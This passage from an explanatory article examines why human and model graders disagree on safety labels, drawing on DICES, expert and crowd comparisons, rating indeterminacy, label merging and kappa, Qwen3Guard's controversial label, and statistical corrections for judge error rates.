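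To check the group rules, Oesterling and colleagues took the conversations that group A called unsafe and group B called safe, and calculated the share that matched a rule unique to A and no rule the groups shared. They conclude that the unique rules apply mainly where the groups disagree. The measure can't show that, because it ignores conversations where the groups agree, so a rule that matched every conversation could get a perfect score. The researchers do not claim that demographic identity causes the differences, and they warn against using the group rules to predict what an individual will think.

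Another limit is that rules count only towards "unsafe". The researchers suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to those of the majority, so that a response counts as unsafe if any group objects. In the invented example, the three strict annotators would then decide the label for every deflection. An annotator who considers a response harmless has no rule to add, and neither does one who thinks a refusal does harm.

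### Experts against the crowd

The three patterns in DICES all involve annotators who were stricter than the experts, but the crowd as a whole was more lenient. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, compared the experts' labels with the majority vote of 104 annotators, leaving out the 19 flagged ones:

| | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Crowd majority: safe** | 46% | 30% |
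| **Crowd majority: unsafe** | 4% | 20% |

The crowd missed 60% of the conversations the experts called unsafe and flagged 8% of those the experts called safe. Of the 119 disagreements, about 105 were misses and 14 were flags, which gives a McNemar statistic of about 70. Chance can't explain an imbalance this large, but the confusion matrix fits a careless crowd, an unclear rule and a crowd with a different idea of safety equally well.

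To explain the disagreement, Wang and colleagues compared the reasons that experts and crowd annotators chose for their "unsafe" labels. The experts cited bias about inherited attributes, such as race, about twice as often as the crowd (24.6% against 11.6%), and bias about gender or sexuality about four times as often (11.5% against 2.8%). The crowd more often cited harmful advice and responses that tolerated abuse of the chatbot. This suggests that the two groups weighed harms differently.

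Experts and annotators cited violations of company policy about equally often, but for different conversations, so comparing their totals would have hidden the disagreement. The correlation between their labels was 0.39, the lowest of all the reasons cited, compared with 0.70 for political content. In one conversation, a user celebrated the Fourth of July with fireworks and the chatbot joined in. The experts labelled the conversation unsafe because fireworks are regulated goods. Firework laws vary between US states, and an annotator who had never seen the company's rule had little chance of applying it.

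The crowd and the experts agreed least about sexism, with a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.08. Wang and colleagues argue that random noise can't be the reason, because the share of annotators who voted "unsafe" varied relatively little across these conversations. But noise can produce a steady share too. If 104 annotators each voted "unsafe" at random 30% of the time, the share would stay between about 21% and 39% in almost every conversation. It would be better to check whether the same annotators voted "unsafe" each time.

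The experts may not have applied one rule to deflections. In another conversation, a user asked why Asian people are "so scrawny". The chatbot deflected by saying it might not be the best one to ask, then followed up by asking why the user wanted to know. The experts labelled the conversation unsafe, citing bias, while 70 of the 104 annotators labelled it safe. Yet Oesterling and colleagues say the experts labelled deflections and follow-up questions as safe. The experts may have distinguished between kinds of deflection, or they may have been inconsistent. DICES has only one expert label per conversation and no information about the experts' backgrounds, so nobody can measure how often two experts would have disagreed.

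### Agreement with the average annotator

A developer who doesn't want to rely on experts might compare a judge with the average of many annotators. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, did this for five language models, using the ratings of 112 DICES annotators. They calculated the correlation between each model's safe or unsafe labels and the share of annotators who had called the conversation unsafe:

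| Rater | Correlation with the average |
|---|---|
| Median individual annotator | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.58 |
| Average of three random annotators | 0.72 |

All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are a historical benchmark and not a guide to current judges.

GPT-4's labels correlated more strongly with the average than those of about four in five individual annotators. This correlation measures how typical a rater's labels are, so GPT-4 wasn't necessarily better than those annotators at recognising harm. In the invented example, each of the seven lenient annotators has a correlation of 0.96 with the average, and each of the three strict ones has 0.73. If seven were strict and three lenient, these figures would swap.

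Movva and colleagues also read the conversations on which GPT-4 and most annotators disagreed. GPT-4 rated 27 conversations safe that most annotators called unsafe, and 21 unsafe that most annotators called safe. McNemar's statistic is only 0.75, so the matrix shows no systematic difference. But in 17 of the 27, the user had asked for advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal matter, and the chatbot had given an innocuous answer. In 15 of the 21, the chatbot had made a biased statement that the annotators didn't consider harmful, or had responded neutrally to a hateful remark. The annotators were stricter about advice and GPT-4 was stricter about bias, and these differences nearly cancelled out in the totals.

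The experts in Wang and colleagues' comparison differed from the crowd in a similar way, citing bias more often and harmful advice less often. Some of GPT-4's apparent errors would therefore probably disappear if the experts' labels were the reference, though neither paper tests this.

Movva and colleagues found no demographic group whose ratings GPT-4 matched significantly better or worse than expected by chance, but they stress that DICES is too small to rule out such differences. Individual annotators' agreement with GPT-4 varied about as much within groups as across the whole pool. This is a reason for caution about the group rules that Oesterling and colleagues report, since a group's majority label can hide much disagreement among its members.

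### When more than one label is defensible

The invented example assumes that every annotator has one firm view of deflections, but some might find both "safe" and "unsafe" reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation, known as *rating indeterminacy*. Most labelling tasks use *forced choice*, in which a rater must pick one label. The paper compares forced choice with *response sets*, in which a rater marks every label that could reasonably apply.

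Suppose that four of the ten annotators think only "safe" is defensible for a deflection, two think only "unsafe" is, and four think both are. Under forced choice, three of the four who accept both labels pick "safe" and one picks "unsafe". The result is the same seven-to-three split as before, although only two annotators now reject the label "safe". If all four had picked "unsafe" out of caution, the vote would be four to six, and the majority label would change even though nobody's opinion had.

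Guerdan and colleagues express this as

O = F × E × θ

Here θ lists the share of raters who would endorse each response set after careful thought. The matrix E contains the probabilities of slips, F contains the probabilities of picking each label from a given set, and O is the resulting split of forced choices. In the example there are no slips, so the share that picks "safe" is 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.7.

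We can't work out which labels annotators accept from O alone. With two labels, a forced-choice vote gives one number, the share of annotators who picked "unsafe". Even without slips, there are two unknown shares, for example the annotators who accept only "safe" and those who accept only "unsafe". Asking annotators for their response sets, meaning every label they accept, gives both shares.

The difference can determine which judge a developer chooses. Suppose that judge X labels all deflections safe, judge Y labels them all unsafe, and both label refusals and harmful answers correctly. X matches the forced-choice majority on all 300 items and Y on 200, so the developer picks X. But if the developer wants to block any response for which at least half of the annotators would accept the label "unsafe", Y is the better choice, because six of the ten annotators accept that label for a deflection.

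Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models as judges of toxicity in online comments. The usual method of choosing a judge picked one that performed 34% worse than the one picked by a method that allows for indeterminacy. In the final version of the paper, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, the largest gap was 31%. Both figures compare how well the judges serve a goal defined by response sets, so a developer who wants to predict forced choices would have no reason to switch methods.

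The framework also assumes that every rater is equally likely to make a slip on a given item, and that raters with the same response set pick from it in the same way. But individual habits can differ considerably, as they did in the "interest" study, where one annotator overused one word sense.

### Labels under a written policy

Labels about values can still be wrong. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) distinguishes two purposes for labelling. *Descriptive* annotation encourages annotators to give their own opinions, so that the dataset records a range of beliefs. *Prescriptive* annotation asks them to apply one belief set out in the guidelines, so that a model can learn to apply it to new texts.

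In a prescriptive task, a label can be wrong relative to the policy. If the policy is that deflections are safe, the three strict annotators are wrong about half of the safe items, and adding more strict annotators would not change that. The confusion matrix then measures how closely each annotator follows the policy. This is useful to a company that must apply the same rules to every user, and *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends prescriptive guidelines for content moderation systems.

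In a descriptive task, an annotator's label is evidence of what that annotator believes. It can be wrong only through a slip, such as a misclick or a misreading of the text. A matrix comparing each annotator with the majority is still informative, but it mostly counts differences of opinion, so "error rate" is the wrong name for the result.

The prescriptive reading holds only if the policy covers the item and the reference label applies the policy correctly. Both conditions are doubtful for the deflections in DICES. When a policy doesn't mention deflections, an expert who labels one "safe" is making a new rule. An annotator who labels it "unsafe" breaks that rule only if it was already written down.

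Many safety tasks also mix the two purposes. The DICES annotators had to say whether a response was biased or harmful, which depends partly on opinion, and whether it violated specific company guidelines, which does not. Wang and colleagues argue that safety labelling always involves both purposes. An analyst can at least analyse the questions separately, using the experts' labels as the reference for company guidelines and no reference for the questions of opinion.

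### Who sets the policy

A confusion matrix that measures conformity to a policy cannot show whether the policy is good. In DICES, the reference labels came from the kind of experts who typically write the guidelines and oversee safety evaluations, so an annotator with a low error rate judges as the policy writers do. Wang and colleagues describe the gap between the crowd and the experts as a difference in expertise: the experts know what the law and the company require, while the crowd knows from experience what harms people in different communities.

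In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied enthusiastically. The experts labelled this unsafe, as did 71% of Black annotators, 70% of Latino annotators and 59% of Asian annotators, but only 44% of White annotators. Each group had only 21 to 25 members, and Wang and colleagues chose the conversation as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of a general difference. But it does show that experts sometimes agree with most minority annotators.

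A policy also determines which harms have a label. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a Strange Pic*, asked 637 people to judge AI-generated images for bias, sexual content and violence, and analysed 5,372 optional comments. The annotators often mentioned things outside these categories, such as fear or distorted faces. They mentioned fear 233 times, and images considered harmless accounted for the second-largest share of these mentions. If two graders both label a frightening image harmless because no category fits it, the image counts as agreement in the confusion matrix.

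A third of the annotators left no comments and 90 left more than 20 each, so the counts overrepresent those who commented most. The paper also claims that guidelines influence the moral terms annotators use to justify their labels. The evidence for this is weaker because it relies on GPT-4o to detect moral values in text. In a test on posts labelled by people, GPT-4o found only 19% to 42% of the examples, depending on the value.

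Replacing the experts with a majority vote still requires choosing whose standard to use, because someone has to decide who gets a vote. DICES recruited roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black, Latino and White annotators, and the White annotators called conversations safe more often than the other groups did. A sample that matched the US population would contain a larger share of White annotators, so some of the majority labels would probably change from "unsafe" to "safe".

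## What should be done once a confused pair is found?

The remedy depends on why graders mix up the two labels, so someone should read a sample of the disputed items before choosing one.

| Cause | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | Relabel the items and retrain the annotators | Reviewers also spend time on labels that were right |
| An unclear rule | Write a more precise definition | Someone has to choose a standard, and old labels may no longer fit it |
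| One label that carries two judgements | Ask two questions | Each item takes longer, and a rule has to combine the answers |
| Different standards | Keep every annotator's label | Each item needs several annotators |

### Relabelling

Checking labels by hand is slow because many suspicious labels are correct. In Zhu and colleagues' audit of toxicity labels, most of the flagged labels were correct.

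A model can relabel more cheaply. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen Team split its training data in two and used models trained on each part to improve the labels in the other. With the new labels, the guard's average F1 in strict mode rose by 0.47 points across seven sets of prompts. All the gain came from ToxicChat, as the changes on the other six sets cancelled out.

Kye, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels by Efficient Transition Matrix Estimation*, warn that mistakes from automatic relabelling often remain throughout training, so the model learns them as if they were correct. This is a particular risk with a conflated pair, because the relabelling model may confuse the same two labels as the original graders.

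### Merging the two labels

Merging two labels removes all disagreement between them. These are the results for the 600 messages that annotators A and B labelled:

| Labels merged | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 33.3% | 0.675 |
| Hate and harassment | 95.0% | 55.0% | 0.889 |
| Hate and violence | 80.8% | 53.6% | 0.587 |
| Harassment and violence | 80.8% | 58.1% | 0.543 |

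Merging two labels can't lower raw agreement, but it also raises chance agreement, so kappa can move in either direction. *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories* (Warrens, 2010) shows that merging a pair raises kappa if the ratio of observed disagreements to those expected by chance is higher for that pair than for the whole table. The ratio is 100/130 = 0.77 for hate and harassment, 0.12 and 0.10 for the other two pairs, and 130/400 = 0.325 for the whole table.

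Warrens also proves that, apart from trivial cases, every table with three or more labels has a pair whose merger raises kappa and another whose merger lowers it. *A family of multi-rater kappas that can always be increased and decreased* (Warrens, 2012) extends this to more than two graders. A higher kappa is therefore weak evidence for merging two labels. Even in the scattered-error table, where no pair stands out, merging hate and harassment raises kappa from 0.675 to 0.678.

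Categories can also be merged repeatedly. One of Warrens's examples compares the occupational status of 3,500 British fathers and sons. Merging the five categories step by step into two raises kappa from 0.182 to 0.406, even though the underlying data are the same.

Suppose a platform deletes hate but only hides harassment. After the merger, A and B agree that 380 messages belong to the combined category, but the platform can no longer tell from the label which ones to delete. A and B had already agreed on the exact label for 280 of these messages, so the merger discards 280 useful labels to conceal 100 disagreements. Warrens makes the general point that a merged scale may be more reliable but lack face validity, meaning that it no longer appears to measure what it should.

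Merging the two labels makes sense when no decision depends on the distinction, or when the distinction doesn't exist, as with ImageNet's two classes for the same swimsuit. Even then, it is safer to let annotators use both labels and merge them during analysis. If annotators record only the merged label, the items will have to be relabelled to separate the two later.

### Written criteria and separate questions

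If the rule is unclear, better instructions should increase agreement. Hou (2024), in *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, examined this with 400 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset. Two graduate students, one in marketing and one in linguistics, decided whether each tweet was toxic or offensive, without any criteria. Two other linguistics students had five hours of training and answered two questions:

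- Does the tweet explicitly target someone else?
- How aggressive is it, on a scale from 0 to 2? An aggressive expression such as a slur usually adds one point, and something that intensifies it, such as irony or a rhetorical question, adds half a point. A total above 1 puts the tweet at level 2, and a tweet with no aggressive expression stays at 0.

A tweet counted as toxic if it targeted someone else and its aggression level was at least 1. Agreement on toxicity was 76.5% without criteria and 92.5% with them, and kappa was 0.517 and 0.749. The published agreement rates and kappas are enough to calculate both confusion matrices:

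| | Both: toxic | Only the first annotator: toxic | Only the second annotator: toxic | Neither: toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without criteria** | 194 | 22 | 72 | 112 |
| **With criteria** | 312 | 13 | 17 | 58 |

Without criteria, the disagreements were one-sided. The linguistics student called 72 tweets toxic that the marketing student did not, and the reverse happened only 22 times (McNemar's statistic = 26.6). With criteria, the split was 17 to 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

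The criteria may not explain all of the improvement, because the two pairs of annotators were different people. The pair with criteria had similar backgrounds and more training, while Hou deliberately chose a mixed pair for the other condition. A better test would have had the same annotators label comparable tweets before and after learning the criteria.

The line between toxic and non-toxic also moved. Kappa between an annotator with criteria and one without was only 0.29 to 0.40. The annotators with criteria called 81% and 82% of the tweets toxic, compared with 54% and 67% for those without. This increase needs an explanation, because Hou wanted to stop annotators from marking casual speech and African American English as toxic. Agreement between annotators doesn't show that the criteria are good, since two annotators who consistently apply the same bad rule will also agree.

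None of the four annotators agreed with the tweets' original labels more than chance would predict (kappa from −0.09 to −0.04). Hou suggests this may be because the original majority votes came from varying groups of workers. But values this close to zero could also mean that the original labels were matched to the wrong tweets.

The annotators who used the criteria each needed 12 or 13 hours, including training, while the other two needed 4 and 4.5 hours.

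Asking two questions also shows where annotators still disagree, which a single toxicity label would not have done. Kappa was 0.84 for aggression but only 0.59 for whether the tweet targeted someone, and one annotator said that some tweets "could go either way" because they had several sentences. The definition of a target is therefore the next thing to improve.

Safety graders can assess harm and refusal as separate questions, as WildGuard does. But this doesn't help much if graders disagree about one of the questions, as the judges tested by Vishnubhotla and colleagues did about whether advice was safe.

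### Keeping the disagreement

When annotators disagree because they have different standards, a dataset can record the share of them who chose each label. If seven out of ten annotators call a deflection safe, the dataset records it as "70% safe". One developer can then block everything that at least 30% of annotators consider unsafe, and another can set the limit at 50%, without collecting new labels.

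The shares are imprecise unless many people label each item. If three of ten annotators say "unsafe", the 95% interval for the share in the wider population is about 11% to 60%. Hou notes that different viewpoints are also difficult to elicit and to represent in a model, while strict criteria risk overlooking acceptable interpretations. Someone still has to choose the cut-off, but the choice is visible and can be changed.

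### A label between safe and unsafe

A middle label such as "dual-use" or "controversial" gives graders a place to put disputed items. Qwen3Guard defines controversial content as content whose harmfulness depends on the context or may be judged differently in different applications. Because there were few such examples, the Qwen Team created more in four steps:

1. Divide the training data into two halves.
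2. Train two models on the first half, one with a larger share of safe examples and the other with a larger share of unsafe ones. This makes one model stricter than the other.
3. Have both models label the second half, and mark an item "controversial" if they disagree.
4. Swap the halves and repeat.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* contradicts itself about which model is stricter. It first reports that adding safe examples made a model more permissive, but then describes the model with extra safe examples as the strict one.

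This procedure finds items whose classification by a model changes with the mix of its training data. People may disagree about these items, but the items may also be hard for the models to classify for other reasons. An item that people disagree about does not get the middle label if both models confidently classify it as safe.

The Qwen Team then compared versions of the guard trained with and without the label. Strict mode treats "controversial" as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe. These are the F1 scores for prompts:

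| Test set | Without the label | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Average of all seven sets | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |

The average rises to 89.4 only if one picks the better mode for each dataset after seeing the results. If the same mode is used for every dataset, the label does not improve results on prompts. The label is useful because a developer who knows which policy applies can switch between two cut-offs without retraining the guard.

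A middle label also creates two borders where there used to be one. Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked six judges to label the same English requests for advice or decisions as safe, dual-use or unsafe. The unsafe share below is what remains after the two published shares:

| Judge | Safe | Dual-use | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 16.2% | 2.9% |
| Command-A | 75.3% | 23.7% | 1.0% |
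| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.2% | 13.8% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.9% | 29.4% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.5% | 25.1% | 29.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.7% | 58.8% | 28.5% |

The judges disagreed about where "dual-use" begins and ends. Llama and Gemma must have given different labels to at least 68% of the requests. Llama and Claude Haiku used "dual-use" about equally often, but Haiku called over four times as many requests unsafe. The same judges did not also label these requests with only two labels, so it is unknown whether the middle label increased or reduced disagreement. A middle label is most useful when it leads to a different action, such as sending the item to a human reviewer.

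### Correcting a reported rate

Sometimes a developer only needs to know how often a model gives unsafe responses, and can correct the total without correcting individual labels. The correction uses the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of unsafe responses it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of safe responses it passes. If θ is the true unsafe rate, the judge should flag a share

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

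Solving for θ gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which comes from epidemiology:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose that a grader has a sensitivity of 98.4% and a specificity of 86.3%, like the grader of spoken requests on its 500 validation responses. If it flags 20% of a new set of responses, the corrected rate is

(0.200 + 0.863 − 1) / (0.984 + 0.863 − 1) = 7.4%

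If the grader flags 10%, the corrected rate is −4.4%, which is impossible. A grader with this specificity should flag about 13.7% of responses even when all are safe. A result of 10% means either chance has distorted one of the samples or the grader raises fewer false alarms on the new responses. The formula assumes the error rates are the same in both sets, so an impossible result is a reason to check whether they are.

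A wrong assumption about the false-alarm rate can cause a large error even when the answer looks plausible. If the false-alarm rate on the new responses were 5%, a judged rate of 20% would mean a true rate of 16.1%, more than twice the 7.4% calculated above.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this correction to estimate how often reviewers make similar points, and replaces negative estimates with zero. A rate can't be negative, but a negative estimate is a sign that the error rates may not apply, so it is better to report the negative value as well.

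### How certain is the corrected rate?

The error rates are estimates too, so an interval for the corrected rate has to account for their uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for this. In simulations with 1,000 judged items and 200 human-labelled ones, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the uncorrected rate almost never did.

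In the same example, with error rates estimated from 186 unsafe and 314 safe responses, the formula gives an interval of 2.0% to 12.3% if the grader flags 20% of 1,000 new responses. Even if the grader judged an unlimited number of new responses, the interval would only narrow to 2.8% to 11.2%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 314 safe responses in the validation sample. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting the mix of human-labelled items. Under their rule, the sample here would have about ten times as many safe responses as unsafe ones.

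If the grader flags 10% of 1,000 responses, most of the interval is negative. Lee and colleagues cut off the negative values, which leaves 0% to 0.4%. This looks like precise evidence that the model is very safe, but the estimate suggests that something may be wrong with the correction.

The correction can also be a poor use of human labels. If people labelled 500 randomly chosen responses from the new set and found 7.4% unsafe, the interval would be about 5.1% to 9.7%, narrower than the corrected judge could give with its 500 validation labels. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two responses, and found none accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise than using the human labels directly. A judge on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, was accurate enough. The correction makes more sense when the validation labels already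 exist and the error rates carry over to the new set.

Comparing two models is riskier. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large judged two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but according to the judge's raw verdicts it was 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates increased the apparent deficit to 33.0 points, with an interval of 19.4 to 49.3.

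This happened because the judge was much worse at grading the first model's answers. Fiedler measures a judge's quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was 0.38 for the second model's answers and only 0.09 for the first's. The correction divides by this number, so a small value magnifies any error in the assumed rates.

Fiedler recommends estimating the error rates separately for each model and reporting them with intervals. He also tested PPI++, which starts from each model's human-labelled accuracy and uses the judge's verdicts only to adjust it. With PPI++, he found that the first model was better, but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the two approaches and, according to Fiedler, finds PPI++ more precise. However, PPI++ needs new human labels for each model, which sharing error rates was meant to avoid.

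### Correcting the training loss

A noise transition matrix can also help a classifier learn from flawed labels without changing them. The classifier predicts the true label, and the matrix converts this into a prediction of the recorded label:

P(recorded as j) = Σ_i P(true label is i) × T_ij

Training then compares this prediction with the label in the dataset. In the absorption table, B records 65% of hateful messages as harassment and never makes the opposite mistake. Suppose the classifier gives a message a 90% probability of being hate, but B recorded it as harassment. Ordinary training would give the recorded label a probability of 10%, for a loss of −ln 0.1 = 2.30. With the matrix, the label's probability is 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 1 = 68.5% and the loss is 0.38, so the classifier is penalised much less for predicting hate.

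Kye and colleagues estimate the matrix from a small set of correctly labelled items. They train a second classifier to predict the recorded labels, then average its predictions over the items with each true label. Each average forms one row of the matrix. If the matrix is correct, training with it on enough data produces the same classifier as training on correct labels.

Correcting with a wrong matrix can be worse than not correcting at all. Suppose annotators label 10% of hateful messages as harassment, but the matrix lists the rate as 35%. In a group of similar messages, 60% are hateful, so 54% have the label "hate". The classifier learns a probability of 54% without correction, which is 6 points too low. It learns 0.54 / 0.65 = 83% with the wrong matrix, which is 23 points too high. In this example, correction makes the classifier less accurate if the estimated error rate is above about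 18%.

A matrix with the right averages can still fail if errors depend on the message. With B's strict cut-off, no subtle hateful message is labelled "hate", so the classifier can fit the labels perfectly by treating all the subtle messages as harassment. Kye and colleagues also assume that errors depend only on the true label, though their method performed well on a dataset of clothing photographs where that assumption was false.

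Where annotators have different standards, a matrix based on the majority's labels also trains the classifier to ignore the minority's view.
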